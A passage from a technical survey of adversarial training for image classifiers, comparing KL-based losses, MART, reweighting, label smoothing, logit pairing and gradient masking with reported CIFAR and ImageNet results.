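when $a = b = 1$. Here $\mathrm{sg}$ is a stop-gradient, which treats whatever is inside it as a constant. The squared error therefore trains only the clean logits, and the cross-entropy, with the clean prediction as a soft label, trains only the adversarial ones. The equivalence concerns gradients and not values: in the example the new loss is about 1.18 and the KL divergence 0.21. In training, the two forms gave nearly the same network, with 30.20% and 30.29% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-100.

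The weights $p_j p_k$ shrink quickly as the clean prediction becomes confident. For a clean prediction of (0.98, 0.01, 0.01), the largest weight is 0.0098, about a fourteenth of the 0.14 above, so the squared error has almost no effect on the clean logits. When the clean prediction is confident and wrong, the pairs with the largest weights include the wrong class.

### The improved and generalised KL losses

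Cui and colleagues made two changes to the decoupled form and called the result the improved KL loss.

The first change removes the stop-gradient from the adversarial logits, so that the squared error pulls the clean and adversarial logits towards each other. Part of the motivation was knowledge distillation, where a small network learns to match a fixed larger one. Because the larger network's logits never change, the squared error in ordinary KL has no effect. In adversarial training, both sets of logits already receive gradients, so there was less of a problem to fix.

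The second change replaces the weights $p_j p_k$ with $\bar p_j \bar p_k$, where $\bar p$ is the average prediction over all training images with the same label. The weights for a badly misclassified image then no longer depend only on its own prediction. Cui and colleagues also computed these averages at a temperature of 4, dividing the logits by 4 before the softmax. This flattens the weights, so pairs of unlikely classes count for more.

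*Generalized Kullback-Leibler Divergence Loss* (Cui, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by an overlapping group, made this flattening a separate part of the method. It raises each weight, taken from either a single image or a class average, to a power between 0 and 1, and uses 0.4. In the example, the weights 0.14 and 0.02 become 0.46 and 0.21, so the ratio between them falls from seven to about two. The generalised loss otherwise keeps the structure of the improved loss, and the paper adds experiments on distilling vision-language models.

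The extra rows show where the gain on CIFAR-100 comes from. The baseline is an improved TRADES, which also perturbs the network's weights during training and gradually increases the perturbation budget.

| Loss | Clean accuracy (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| KL | 62.87 | 30.29 |
| Decoupled form, same gradients as KL | 62.54 | 30.20 |
| Squared error trains both sides | 62.69 | 30.42 |
| Flattened weights from each image | 64.15 | 31.70 |
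| Flattened weights from class averages | 65.76 | 31.91 |

Training both sides added only 0.2 points of robust accuracy. Flattening the weights added 1.3 points, and then using class averages added another 0.2, along with 1.6 points of clean accuracy. The first paper credited the whole last step to class-wide information, but its temperature sweep complicates this. Class averages without flattening reached 31.35% under AutoAttack, though clean accuracy fell to 59.99%. Either change alone therefore gives most of the gain in robust accuracy, and their effects largely overlap.

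The final loss is also further from KL than its derivation would imply. A rescaled KL divergence would need $a$ and $b$ to be equal, but the chosen settings are $a = 20$ and $b = 5$, which make the squared error the dominant part of the loss.

Two results support the gain. Every setting in the sweeps of $a$, $b$ and the flattening beat the baseline under AutoAttack, the lowest at 30.95%. The improvement was also larger under AutoAttack (1.6 points) than under PGD-20 (0.7 points), the reverse of what gradient masking would produce. The clean accuracy is less certain, because Cui and colleagues report 65.76% in the ablation and 63.40% in another table, with the same AutoAttack figure in both.

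On CIFAR-10, the improved loss reached 57.09% under AutoAttack with a WRN-34-10 and no extra data. An earlier model with weight perturbation reached 56.17%, but its training differed in more than the loss. To isolate the effect of the loss, Cui and colleagues took an existing recipe that uses 20 million generated images and replaced only the KL term. Robust accuracy rose from 67.31% to 67.75%, and clean accuracy fell from 92.44% to 92.16%. On CIFAR-100 with 50 million generated images, the improved loss raised robust accuracy from 38.83% to 39.18%, and the generalised loss reached 39.37%. All of these figures are averages of three runs. When the rest of the recipe is fixed and data are plentiful, a better KL term raises robust accuracy by about half a point.

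### MART

Class averages limit the influence of misclassified images on the weights. An earlier method, MART, applies a larger KL term to these images. Wang, Zou and colleagues (2020) point out in *Improving Adversarial Robustness Requires Revisiting Misclassified Examples* that an adversarial example is normally defined as an input that the network classified correctly before the attack. During training, however, the network misclassifies many clean images, and plain adversarial training and TRADES treat these the same way as correctly classified ones.

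To see whether the difference matters, they trained an eight-layer network on CIFAR-10 with plain adversarial training until it classified 87% of the clean training images correctly. They took the 13% it got wrong and an equal number of the images it got right, then retrained the network, treating one group differently each time.

Leaving the misclassified images unperturbed lowered robust accuracy sharply, while leaving the correctly classified images unperturbed had little effect. Attacking the misclassified images with one-step FGSM instead of ten-step PGD made little difference. Adding a KL term to the training loss helped for both groups, but clearly more for the misclassified images. Wang and colleagues concluded that the outer minimisation on misclassified images matters more than the strength of the attack on them.

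Their derivation follows the same division. If the clean prediction is right, "the attack changes the prediction" and "the attacked prediction is wrong" are the same event, so a count of prediction changes adds nothing to a count of robust errors. If the clean prediction is wrong, the events differ. A penalty on change then gives the network something achievable to learn from an image that it cannot classify even without an attack. Wang and colleagues add the penalty only for misclassified images, and then replace the yes-or-no condition with the smooth quantity $1 - p_y$, where $p_y$ is the clean probability of the correct class. The resulting loss is

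$$-\log q_y - \log\Big(1 - \max_{k\ne y} q_k\Big) + \beta\,(1 - p_y)\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)$$

The first two terms form the *boosted cross-entropy*. The first is ordinary cross-entropy on the adversarial image. The second penalises the probability given to the most likely wrong class, which encourages a wider margin. The stated reason for this loss is that adversarial images need a more complicated decision boundary than clean ones, and so a stronger training signal.

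For the three-class example, the boosted cross-entropy is $0.92 + 0.69 = 1.61$. The KL weight is $1 - 0.7 = 0.3$, so at $\beta = 5$ the last term adds $5 \times 0.3 \times 0.208 \approx 0.31$. If the clean probability of the correct class were 0.2 instead of 0.7, the weight would be 0.8 and the same divergence would add 2.7 times as much.

MART's loss has no cross-entropy term on the clean image. The weight on its KL term partly makes up for this, because training can also lower the loss by raising $p_y$. In the example, this cancels about 60% of the KL term's downward push on the clean logit of the correct class.

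Wang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 with parts of the loss removed or replaced one at a time. Accuracy under PGD-20 fell when they dropped the KL term or its weight, or replaced boosted cross-entropy with ordinary cross-entropy. The weight $1 - p_y$ helped throughout training, whereas the KL term mainly reduced overfitting after epoch 80. Making the attack maximise the KL divergence, as TRADES does, did not help.

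In the main comparison, a ResNet-18 trained with MART reached 55.57% under PGD-20, against 50.25% for TRADES and 47.55% for plain adversarial training. However, the two methods may not have shared a training set-up, because the clean and PGD-20 accuracies reported for TRADES are identical to those in Zhang and colleagues' own sweep at $\beta = 4$. With a WRN-34-10, MART's lead over TRADES was smaller, at 58.56% against 56.40% for the best epoch and 57.39% against 53.16% for the last. MART therefore lost less accuracy to overfitting.

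### MART and other reweighting under stronger attacks

None of those results used AutoAttack, which appeared in the same year. *D2R* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) lists later figures for a WRN-34-10 on CIFAR-10. C&W in the table is the Carlini–Wagner attack, which tries to reduce the margin between the correct class and the highest-scoring incorrect class.

| Method | Clean (%) | PGD-50 (%) | C&W (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
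|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 85.17 | 54.88 | 53.91 | 51.69 |
| TRADES | 85.72 | 55.90 | 53.87 | 53.40 |
| MART | 84.17 | 58.06 | 54.58 | 51.10 |
| GAIRAT | 86.30 | 58.74 | 45.57 | 40.30 |

MART leads TRADES by 2.2 points under PGD-50 but trails it by 2.3 under AutoAttack, where it also falls slightly below plain adversarial training. MART had passed Wang and colleagues' checks for gradient masking. PGD was stronger than FGSM, direct attacks were stronger than attacks transferred from another network, and SPSA, which needs no gradients, was no stronger than PGD. These checks are good at finding severe masking but can miss an overestimate of robustness by a few points.

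GAIRAT (*Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training*, 2021) is a more extreme case. It gives a larger loss weight to adversarial images whose clean originals lie close to the decision boundary, and a smaller one to those whose originals lie far from it. It has the highest PGD-50 figure in the table and by far the lowest AutoAttack figure, and most of the 18-point drop between them already appears under C&W. The reweighting made the network resistant specifically to attacks that maximise cross-entropy, so a ranking based only on PGD would almost reverse the AutoAttack ranking.

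### Softer labels for hard examples

MART and GAIRAT both increase the emphasis on difficult images during training. Lee, Lee and colleagues argue for reducing it in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*.

Their argument starts with a two-class logistic classifier. For a positive example with score $s$, the size of the loss gradient depends mainly on $1 - \sigma(s)$, where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function. Suppose an attack lowers every score by 1. Then $1 - \sigma(s)$ rises from 0.018 to 0.047 for an easy example with a score of 4, and from 0.38 to 0.62 for a hard one with a score of 0.5. The attack thus makes hard examples harder by much more than it does easy ones, and Lee and colleagues proved that this difference grows with the perturbation budget.

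They then propose that a network can fit such hard examples under attack only by memorising them. Their experiments on CIFAR-10, which measure difficulty by how often the network misclassifies an image during training, are good evidence for this.

- When they left the 5,000 hardest images out of adversarial training, the network had 0% robust accuracy on them. When they included those images, it reached up to 100%. Easy images that the network had not trained on still had substantial robust accuracy.
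- Ordinary training on only the 10,000 hardest images gave 77.60% test accuracy, almost as good as the 78.46% from the 10,000 easiest. Adversarial training on the same hard images gave 19.92% clean and 8.68% robust accuracy, which is below random guessing. The easy images gave 61.63% and 39.56%.
- Removing the 10,000 hardest images from the full training set raised robust accuracy from 51.80% to 53.36% and lowered clean accuracy from 87.19% to 84.70%. Removing the 10,000 easiest lowered robust accuracy to 49.71%.

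Lee and colleagues also prove that adding hard examples lowers robust accuracy, but this proof is weaker evidence because it assumes most of its conclusion. It assumes that hard examples contain no robust features, only fragile ones and a feature that helps in training but fails on new images.

The pruning result seems to conflict with MART's first experiment, in which misclassified images mattered most. But Wang and colleagues kept those images and only stopped perturbing them, so the network still learned to fit their labels and could use fragile features to do so. Lee and colleagues removed hard images altogether. Both results would be expected if hard images contain mostly fragile features.

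Pruning requires a cut-off, and beyond roughly the hardest 20% it began to do harm. Lee and colleagues therefore keep all the images and soften their labels. In *difficulty proportional label smoothing*, the target probability of the correct class is

$$t = 1 - (1 - t_{\min})\,s$$

where $s$ is the image's difficulty, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The easiest image keeps its full label, the hardest has a target of $t_{\min}$, and the other classes share the remainder. Training measures difficulty on clean images for the first 90 epochs and applies the softened labels after that.

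They tested with adaptive auto attack (A³), a faster alternative to AutoAttack that also combines several strategies to find reliable upper bounds on robust accuracy. With a WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10, plain adversarial training improved from 51.80% to 54.03% under A³, with almost no change in clean accuracy. Uniform label smoothing with the same average strength reached only 51.99%, so the benefit came from concentrating the smoothing on hard images. TRADES improved from 54.08% to 55.19% on CIFAR-10 and from 28.05% to 29.68% on CIFAR-100.

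The method also improved MART's accuracy under A³ from 52.19% to 53.18%. Without it, MART was ahead of TRADES under PGD (59.05% against 58.46%) but behind it under A³ (52.19% against 54.08%). Liu and colleagues' table shows the same reversal with a different network and a different strong attack.

PGD also exaggerated some of the gains from softer labels. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, softer labels raised the accuracy of plain adversarial training from 52.88% to 76.53% under PGD, a gain of almost 24 points. Under A³, accuracy rose from 35.20% to 42.01%, which is still the largest gain in the paper but less than a third of the gain under PGD.

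### Changing the distance

Like reweighting, the choice of distance changes how much an image counts, though less visibly, because each distance has its own gradient for mild and severe attacks. The next table compares five distances. The clean prediction is always (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), the mild attack changes it to (0.4, 0.5, 0.1), and the severe attack changes it to (0.01, 0.98, 0.01). The last two columns give the gradient on the correct class's adversarial logit, where a more negative value means a stronger pull back towards the correct class.

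| Distance | Value, mild attack | Largest possible value | Gradient, mild attack | Gradient, severe attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL, clean output first (TRADES) | 0.21 | unlimited | −0.30 | −0.69 |
| KL, adversarial output first | 0.23 | unlimited | −0.32 | −0.06 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 0.05 | 0.69 | −0.07 | −0.02 |
| Fisher–Rao, squared | 0.44 | 9.87 | −0.62 | −0.37 |
| Squared error on probabilities | 0.18 | 2 | −0.26 | −0.03 |

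A constant factor between two rows means little, because the regularisation weight can absorb it. The distances differ in how their gradients change from the mild to the severe attack. Only the gradient of the KL term in TRADES grows when the attack does more damage. The other gradients shrink, because they contain a factor that vanishes as the correct class's adversarial probability approaches zero. This wastes training signal on images that the network could still learn, but it also keeps the network from memorising images that it can't learn.

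The *Jensen–Shannon divergence* is the average of two KL divergences, one from each prediction to the midpoint between them. It is symmetric and never exceeds $\log 2$.

The *Fisher–Rao distance* has a geometric meaning. The square roots of a set of probabilities, squared and added, give 1, so they mark a point on a sphere of radius 1. The distance is twice the angle between the two points:

$$d_{\mathrm{FR}}(p,q) = 2\arccos\sum_k \sqrt{p_k q_k}$$

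For small changes, half the square of the Fisher–Rao distance is nearly equal to the KL divergence. In the example it is 0.22, between the two KL values of 0.21 and 0.23. Replacing KL with the Fisher–Rao distance therefore makes little difference for mild attacks but a considerable difference for severe ones.

Squared error on probabilities is the simplest of the five variants, and its gradient nearly vanishes when the gap between the two predictions is large. The gradient of squared error on logits, which the decoupled KL loss uses, instead keeps growing with the gap.

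### What separates TRADES from plain adversarial training

KL and squared error both belong to the family of *Bregman divergences*. Each member comes from a convex function $\varphi$ and measures how far $\varphi$ at one point lies above its tangent at another:

$$D_\varphi(p,q) = \varphi(p) - \varphi(q) - \nabla\varphi(q)\cdot(p - q)$$

Negative entropy, $\sum_k p_k \log p_k$, gives the KL divergence, and the sum of squares gives squared error. All members obey an identity that links three points. Applied to the label, the clean prediction and the adversarial prediction, with negative entropy as $\varphi$, it becomes

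$$-\log q_y = -\log p_y + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) + \sum_k (y_k - p_k)\log\frac{p_k}{q_k}$$

where $y_k$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The left side is the loss of plain adversarial training. The first two terms on the right are the TRADES loss at $\beta = 1$. In the example, the equation reads $0.92 = 0.36 + 0.21 + 0.35$.

TRADES omits the last term. This term contains the factor $y_k - p_k$, so it disappears when the clean prediction is certain and correct, and TRADES and plain adversarial training then have the same loss. They differ on images whose clean prediction has high entropy, meaning that it spreads probability over several classes. On these images, plain adversarial training penalises the attacked prediction for any probability it places outside the labelled class, while the KL term penalises it only for differing from the clean prediction. This fits the findings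 on hard examples, because the clean prediction acts as a softened label and is softest for the images that are hardest to learn.

### Consistency between two attacked views

The Jensen–Shannon divergence has mainly been used to compare attacked predictions with each other, leaving out the clean prediction. In *Consistency Regularization for Adversarial Robustness*, Tack, Yu and colleagues (2021) make two randomly altered versions of each training image, for example by cropping, flipping or changing colours. They attack each version separately and penalise the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two attacked predictions. Before the comparison, they sharpen the predictions with a temperature of 0.5, because adversarially trained networks tend to have low confidence. They add this penalty to the usual adversarial loss, averaged over both versions.

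The reasoning is that the wrong class an attack produces carries information about the image, since it is most often the class that was already the most likely wrong answer on the clean image. Two views of the same object should therefore be misclassified in the same way under attack. If they aren't, the network has probably learned something specific to one view.

A comparison on CIFAR-10 with a small residual network isolates the effect of attacking the views, since all versions used the same strong set of image alterations.

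| Added term | Clean accuracy (%) | PGD-100 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.41 | 55.18 |
| Consistency between two clean views | 88.01 | 53.11 |
| Consistency between two attacked views | 86.45 | 56.38 |

Enforcing consistency between clean views, a standard technique in ordinary training, made the network more accurate but less robust. Attacking only one of the two views was about as bad for robustness, with 53.20% accuracy under PGD-100. The term helped only when both views were adversarial. The 1.2-point gain in this comparison was measured only with PGD, although Tack and colleagues included AutoAttack in their wider evaluation.

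Tack and colleagues mainly wanted to reduce robust overfitting, the decline in test robustness late in training, but they also examined attacks unlike those used in training. Adding their term to TRADES raised accuracy from 29.58% to 48.32% under $\ell_1$ attacks, which limit the total change over all pixels. The method processes two views of every image, but they report nearly the same robust accuracy after halving the number of training steps to match the baseline's compute.

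### RegMix and D2R

Two methods from 2025 return to the choice between KL and squared error. Both papers report AutoAttack results.

*RegMix* (Liu and Ojha, 2025) addresses fast adversarial training, which computes the attack in very few steps. Its baseline, FGSM-PGK, penalises the squared distance between the outputs for the starting and final perturbations of the same image, a measure that treats the two outputs alike. *RegMix* replaces this with KL divergences in both directions, giving more weight to the direction in which the output for the starting perturbation is the target. It also adds a KL term that pulls the output for the final perturbation towards the clean prediction.

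With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, this raised accuracy under PGD-10 from 56.08% to 57.46%, but accuracy under AutoAttack rose only from 49.51% to 49.86%. Clean accuracy fell from 81.58% to 80.08%. On CIFAR-100, AutoAttack accuracy rose by 0.56 points and clean accuracy fell by 2.7 points. The weights also had to change a lot between datasets, from 50, 20 and 20 on CIFAR-10 to 1,200, 700 and 700 on CIFAR-100.

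RegMix made more difference to stability. On a WRN-34-10, the baseline's accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 52.36% at its best epoch to 40.25% at the last, while RegMix stayed at 53.04%. With a budget of 16/255, the baseline was slightly ahead at its best epoch, 34.81% against 34.59%, but later fell to 26.67%, while RegMix had no such collapse. Little of this advantage remains if the best epoch can be chosen by testing during training.

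Liu and colleagues designed D2R for two networks that train together. A small guide network learns from clean images, and a larger target network learns to match the guide's clean outputs when given adversarial versions of those images. An earlier method, LBGAT, compared the two outputs by squared error. D2R keeps the squared error and adds a KL divergence between the same outputs, with a weight of 30. It adds a second KL-based term for the two networks' clean predictions. It also uses both networks in the attack, which searches for the image where the target's output is furthest from the guide's clean output.

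On CIFAR-10 with a WRN-34-10, the full method raised accuracy under AutoAttack from LBGAT's 52.23% to 54.65%, but lowered clean accuracy from 88.22% to 85.68%. In the ablation, much of this change comes from the weight of the KL term. Adding the term to D2R with a weight of 30, and changing nothing else, raised robust accuracy from 52.80% to 53.87% and lowered clean accuracy from 88.35% to 85.87%. This is the usual trade-off, with more than two points of clean accuracy lost for each point of robust accuracy gained. The altered attack had a better trade-off, adding 0.6 points of robust accuracy and losing only 0.3 points of clean accuracy. Under AutoAttack, the full method improved on LBGAT by 0.28 points on CIFAR-100 and 1.19 points on Tiny ImageNet.

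The term for the clean predictions is the absolute difference between the KL divergences in the two directions, so it is zero whenever those are equal, even if the predictions disagree. For example, if the guide gives (0.9, 0.1) and the target gives (0.1, 0.9), both divergences are 1.76 and the term is zero. Raising its weight from 1 to 20 increased accuracy under AutoAttack by 0.17 points, which could be random variation between training runs.

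## Logit pairing and false robustness

The KL term of TRADES closely resembles an earlier method, logit pairing, which penalises the distance between a network's logits on clean and adversarial inputs. In early 2018, three Google researchers reported that this penalty made ImageNet classifiers far more robust than any earlier method had. Within months, another group attacked the released model and reduced its accuracy to almost zero. TRADES uses a different distance and a different attack, but its basic idea is the same, and some TRADES runs fail in a similar way.

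### Adversarial logit pairing and its cheaper relatives

Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, trained on clean and adversarial images together and added a squared distance between the two sets of logits. Leaving out constant factors, the loss is

$$\mathrm{CE}(x,y) + \mathrm{CE}(x',y) + \lambda\,\|z(x) - z(x')\|_2^2$$

They argued that ordinary adversarial training gives the model the label of an attacked cat photograph, but no signal that the attacked photograph resembles the original. The pairing term supplies that signal. On MNIST it worked better than the KL term of virtual adversarial training, with the KL divergence taken in either direction.

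They also tried two variants that need no attack during training, and so take little more computation than ordinary training. *Clean logit pairing* penalises the distance between the logits of two randomly chosen clean images, usually from different classes. It began as a control experiment, and they were surprised that it seemed to produce robustness by itself. They guessed that it worked by keeping the logits small, so they tried *logit squeezing*, which penalises the size of the logits directly. Both variants add Gaussian noise to the training images.

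| Accuracy under PGD or the strongest attack tried (%) | No pairing | Adversarial logit pairing | Cheaper variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 93.2 | 96.4 | 86.4 (logit squeezing) |
| SVHN | 44.4 | 46.9 | 39.1 (clean logit pairing) |
| ImageNet | 3.9 | 27.9 | – |

The ImageNet result stood out because the best earlier defence had reached 1.5%. The budget was large, at 16/255, but the attacks took at most ten steps. They were also *targeted*, meaning each aimed for one particular wrong class. Kannan and colleagues chose targeted attacks because an untargeted attack on ImageNet can succeed by making the model confuse two similar dog breeds, which they considered uninteresting. But targeted attacks are harder to carry out, so resisting them is a weaker achievement.

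### The refutation

In *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) tested the ImageNet model that Kannan and colleagues had released. Raising the number of PGD steps from 20 to 100 in the released evaluation code lowered accuracy considerably. Their own PGD attack, run for up to 1,000 steps, reduced accuracy to 0.6% and produced its chosen wrong class 98.6% of the time. An untargeted attack reduced accuracy to 0.1%. An undefended network did about as badly at the same perturbation budget, and the defence only increased the number of steps the attack needed.

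Kannan and colleagues acknowledged the result, but said that their published figures came from other models, which they had not released. The test therefore did not directly refute the 27.9% figure. The released model also lacked part of the recommended recipe, because its cross-entropy term used only clean images.

Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, filled most of these gaps. They trained networks with and without adversarial cross-entropy on three datasets and searched over PGD's step size and number of steps. They then repeated the best attack from up to 10,000 random starting points on MNIST and up to 100 on the other datasets, and counted an image as robust only if every attempt failed. Each figure below comes from 1,000 test images, with a budget of 0.3 on MNIST and 16/255 on CIFAR-10.

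| Training | MNIST, default PGD (%) | MNIST, strongest PGD (%) | CIFAR-10, default PGD (%) | CIFAR-10, strongest PGD (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean logit pairing | 62.4 | 4.1 | 2.8 | 0.0 |
| Logit squeezing | 70.6 | 5.0 | 27.0 | 1.7 |
| Clean cross-entropy, with adversarial pairing | 96.0 | 88.9 | 23.6 | 10.7 |
| Clean and adversarial cross-entropy | 95.6 | 88.2 | 18.6 | 7.3 |
| The same, with adversarial pairing | 97.2 | 89.9 | 21.8 | 10.5 |
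| Adversarial cross-entropy only | 95.2 | 88.0 | 16.0 | 6.7 |
| The same, with adversarial pairing | 96.6 | 85.7 | 19.0 | 6.4 |

The two variants that take less compute give almost no robustness. Adversarial logit pairing raised robustness by 1.7 points on MNIST and 3.2 on CIFAR-10 when the cross-entropy covered both clean and adversarial images, but slightly lowered it when the cross-entropy covered only adversarial images.

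On Tiny ImageNet, the result depended even more on the training recipe. The accuracy of a second model released by Kannan and colleagues fell from 31.8% to 3.6% under targeted attacks. When training used only adversarial images, adding the pairing term raised robust accuracy by 0.2 points and lowered clean accuracy by 4.2 points.

The training attack may have caused part of the trouble on ImageNet. Engstrom and colleagues pointed out that a targeted attack lowers the loss for a chosen wrong class instead of raising the loss for the correct one, so the training no longer approximates the min–max objective. Mosbach and colleagues confirmed that the choice of attack matters, at least for networks trained on an even mix of clean and adversarial images. On Tiny ImageNet, such a network had 17.9% robust accuracy when trained with untargeted attacks and 9.4% when trained with targeted ones. Adding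 pairing to the untargeted training raised robust accuracy to 20.1% but lowered clean accuracy from 54.7% to 37.4%.

### Satisfying the penalty without robustness

A pairing term compares the clean logits only with the logits at the point where the attack stopped. Training can lower this term by making the logits vary less throughout the perturbation budget, which would be real robustness. It can also lower it by making the loss surface around the image bumpy, so that the attack stops at a point whose logits are still close to the clean ones. Damaging perturbations then remain within the budget, but PGD rarely reaches them.

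Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss around test images and sometimes found this kind of bumpy surface, with the loss pushed down close to the image. Mosbach and colleagues found many local maxima for clean logit pairing on MNIST, and for some images the attack succeeded only from a well-placed starting point. Such plots are not conclusive. One of their MNIST networks with adversarial pairing had a local maximum at the clean image, which should trap an attack, but the network still kept 88.9% accuracy against their strongest attack.

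The network can also lower the penalty without becoming more robust, by shrinking its logits. In the earlier cat example, the logits were 2.2 and 0 on the clean photograph and 1.0 and 1.4 on the attacked one, so the squared distance is $1.2^2 + 1.4^2 = 3.4$. Halving all four logits reduces it to 0.85. The network still predicts "cat" for the first image and "dog" for the second, and the total cross-entropy on the two images rises only from 1.02 to 1.09. Halving the logits doesn't weaken PGD, because with two classes it leaves the sign of every entry in the input gradient unchanged.

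Summers and Dinneen (2019), in *Improved Adversarial Robustness via Logit Regularization Methods*, argued that this shrinking is a large part of what pairing does. Expanding the square makes the point:

$$\|z - z'\|^2 = \|z\|^2 + \|z'\|^2 - 2\,z\cdot z'$$

The first two terms are logit squeezing, applied to both images, and only the last one pairs them. For the cat, the three terms are 4.84, 2.96 and −4.4. The gradients lead to a similar conclusion. Pairing raises the correct class's logit on the adversarial image, but the adversarial cross-entropy already does that. It also lowers the correct class's clean logit and raises the other classes' clean logits, much as label smoothing does.

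Summers and Dinneen tested this with an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10. Pairing cut the variance of the logits on clean test images from 8.31 to 4.02. Adding logit squeezing to plain adversarial training produced slightly more than half of pairing's gain under a ten-step PGD attack, while adding it to pairing only lowered robustness. They then combined separate pairing and squeezing terms with label smoothing and blended training images.

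Their strongest tests were a 1,000-step PGD attack and SPSA, which estimates the gradient from loss values at random nearby points.

| Training | PGD-20 (%) | PGD, 1,000 steps (%) | SPSA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label smoothing, no adversarial images | 34.4 | 7.2 | 8.9 |
| Plain adversarial training | 45.3 | 45.2 | 45.4 |
| Adversarial logit pairing | 48.5 | 48.3 | 46.1 |
| Combined method | 51.0 | 51.1 | 47.9 |

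Pairing's lead over plain adversarial training falls from about three points under PGD to 0.7 under SPSA, or roughly seven images in the sample of 1,000. Summers and Dinneen conclude that both pairing and their own method probably mask gradients somewhat, which even 1,000 PGD steps do not reveal. The combined method keeps a 2.5-point lead, but its clean accuracy is 68.5%, compared with 75.8% for plain adversarial training.

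### Unstable TRADES runs

The ImageNet model that Engstrom and colleagues broke was trained with clean cross-entropy plus a penalty on the difference between clean and attacked outputs. The TRADES loss has the same structure. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) investigated whether it has the same weakness in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*.

They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 at $\beta = 3$, with a batch size of 256 and a constant learning rate of 0.1. These two runs differ only in the random seed:

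| Run | Clean (%) | PGD-10 (%) | Square Attack (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 53.63 | 24.41 | 24.26 | 20.27 |
| Unstable | 55.93 | 28.72 | 12.15 | 10.42 |

A researcher who compared these networks by clean accuracy and PGD would pick the unstable one, which is about half as robust as the other under AutoAttack. The gradient-free Square Attack causes most of the unstable network's drop in accuracy. In the normal run, it is not meaningfully stronger than PGD-10.

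Li and colleagues called a run unstable if its PGD-10 accuracy exceeded its accuracy under Square Attack by at least eight points. They repeated each setting ten times on CIFAR-100 and counted the unstable runs:

| β | Batch 128, rate 0.01 | Batch 128, rate 0.05 | Batch 128, rate 0.1 | Batch 256, rate 0.1 | Batch 512, rate 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 0 |
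| 6 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

At $\beta = 6$, the value Zhang and colleagues used for their main TRADES result, only two of 50 runs were unstable. The problem was also much rarer on CIFAR-10, where one of six runs failed at $\beta = 1$ and none at 3 or 6. On Tiny ImageNet, two of three runs failed at $\beta = 1$, all three at 3 and none at 6. Most of these experiments kept the learning rate constant, which is unusual. When Li and colleagues lowered it during training on CIFAR-100, all three runs were stable at $\beta = 3$, but all three still failed at $\beta = 1$, averaging 28.8% accuracy under PGD-10 and 4.8% under AutoAttack.

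The published CIFAR-10 results for TRADES at $\beta = 6$ are not in much doubt, particularly where AutoAttack confirms them. A low-$\beta$ result on a dataset with many classes is suspect if PGD is the only attack used to test it.

Li and colleagues trace the instability to the way the attack and the weight update push the KL term in opposite directions. This term measures the divergence between two outputs of the network and doesn't involve the label. They think the network can therefore adapt to the particular perturbations that this attack finds. In an unstable run, training accuracy on attacked images suddenly approached clean training accuracy and in some epochs exceeded it, so the perturbations were helping the network classify the images. When the instability began, at epoch 102, the gradient of the KL term spiked in several batches, while the gradient of the clean cross-entropy stayed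 fairly steady.

The better evidence comes from an experiment that changed only the attack. It kept the TRADES loss for the weight update but generated $x'$ with ordinary PGD on cross-entropy. The overestimation disappeared. Accuracy under AutoAttack was 19.98%, about the same as in normal runs, and clean accuracy was 50.3%, three points lower.

This account does not explain why a larger $\beta$ nearly eliminates the unstable runs. If the KL term causes the problem, giving it more weight should make the problem worse. Perhaps with a small $\beta$ the network's outputs still change so sharply that masking becomes the easiest way to reduce the penalty, but the experiments do not test this.

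Some unstable runs recovered without intervention, which Li and colleagues call *self-healing*. In one run, clean training accuracy dipped at epoch 142 and the signs of masking vanished in the same epoch. They think a difficult batch caused a large weight update, which moved the network out of a rugged region.

Their remedy imitates this. After each epoch, they compute the *first-order stationary condition* (FOSC), which measures how far an attack is from converging. If it exceeds a threshold, they add Gaussian noise to the images in the first ten batches of the next epoch. They also never select a checkpoint whose FOSC is above the threshold. With the seeds that had produced unstable runs, average accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 12.9% to 20.0%, while clean accuracy fell from 54.2% to 52.9%. Adversarial weight perturbation, which is meant to smooth the loss as the weights change, did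 not help; all ten runs with it failed at $\beta = 1$, as did all ten at $\beta = 3$. For most purposes, a larger $\beta$ and a final check with AutoAttack seem simpler.

### Output penalties in single-step training

False robustness is a greater risk in one-step training, where a network can suddenly lose its robustness to multi-step attacks, a failure called *catastrophic overfitting*. In *Guided Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses* (2020), Sriramanan, Addepalli and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on FGSM images. Its accuracy was 92.89% on clean CIFAR-10 images, 96.94% under FGSM and 0% under PGD-500.

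Their own method, *guided adversarial training* (GAT), tries to prevent this by adding the squared distance between the clean and adversarial softmax probabilities to the cross-entropy, both in the attack and in the weight update. This penalty is meant to keep the network's output smooth near each image, so that a single gradient step still finds a damaging perturbation. The attack starts from random noise and omits the penalty in every other iteration to vary the perturbations.

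| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 | Attack steps in training | Clean (%) | PGD-500 (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM with a random start | 1 | 82.83 | 46.03 | 43.12 |
| GAT | 1 | 80.49 | 53.08 | 47.30 |
| Plain adversarial training | several | 82.67 | 46.96 | 44.57 |
| TRADES | 10 | 81.73 | 52.16 | 48.75 |

GAT still outperforms the simpler one-step method under AutoAttack, but by 4.2 points instead of the seven measured with PGD-500. GAT also scores higher than TRADES under PGD but lower under AutoAttack. Between the two tests, GAT's score drops by 5.8 points and TRADES's by 3.4.

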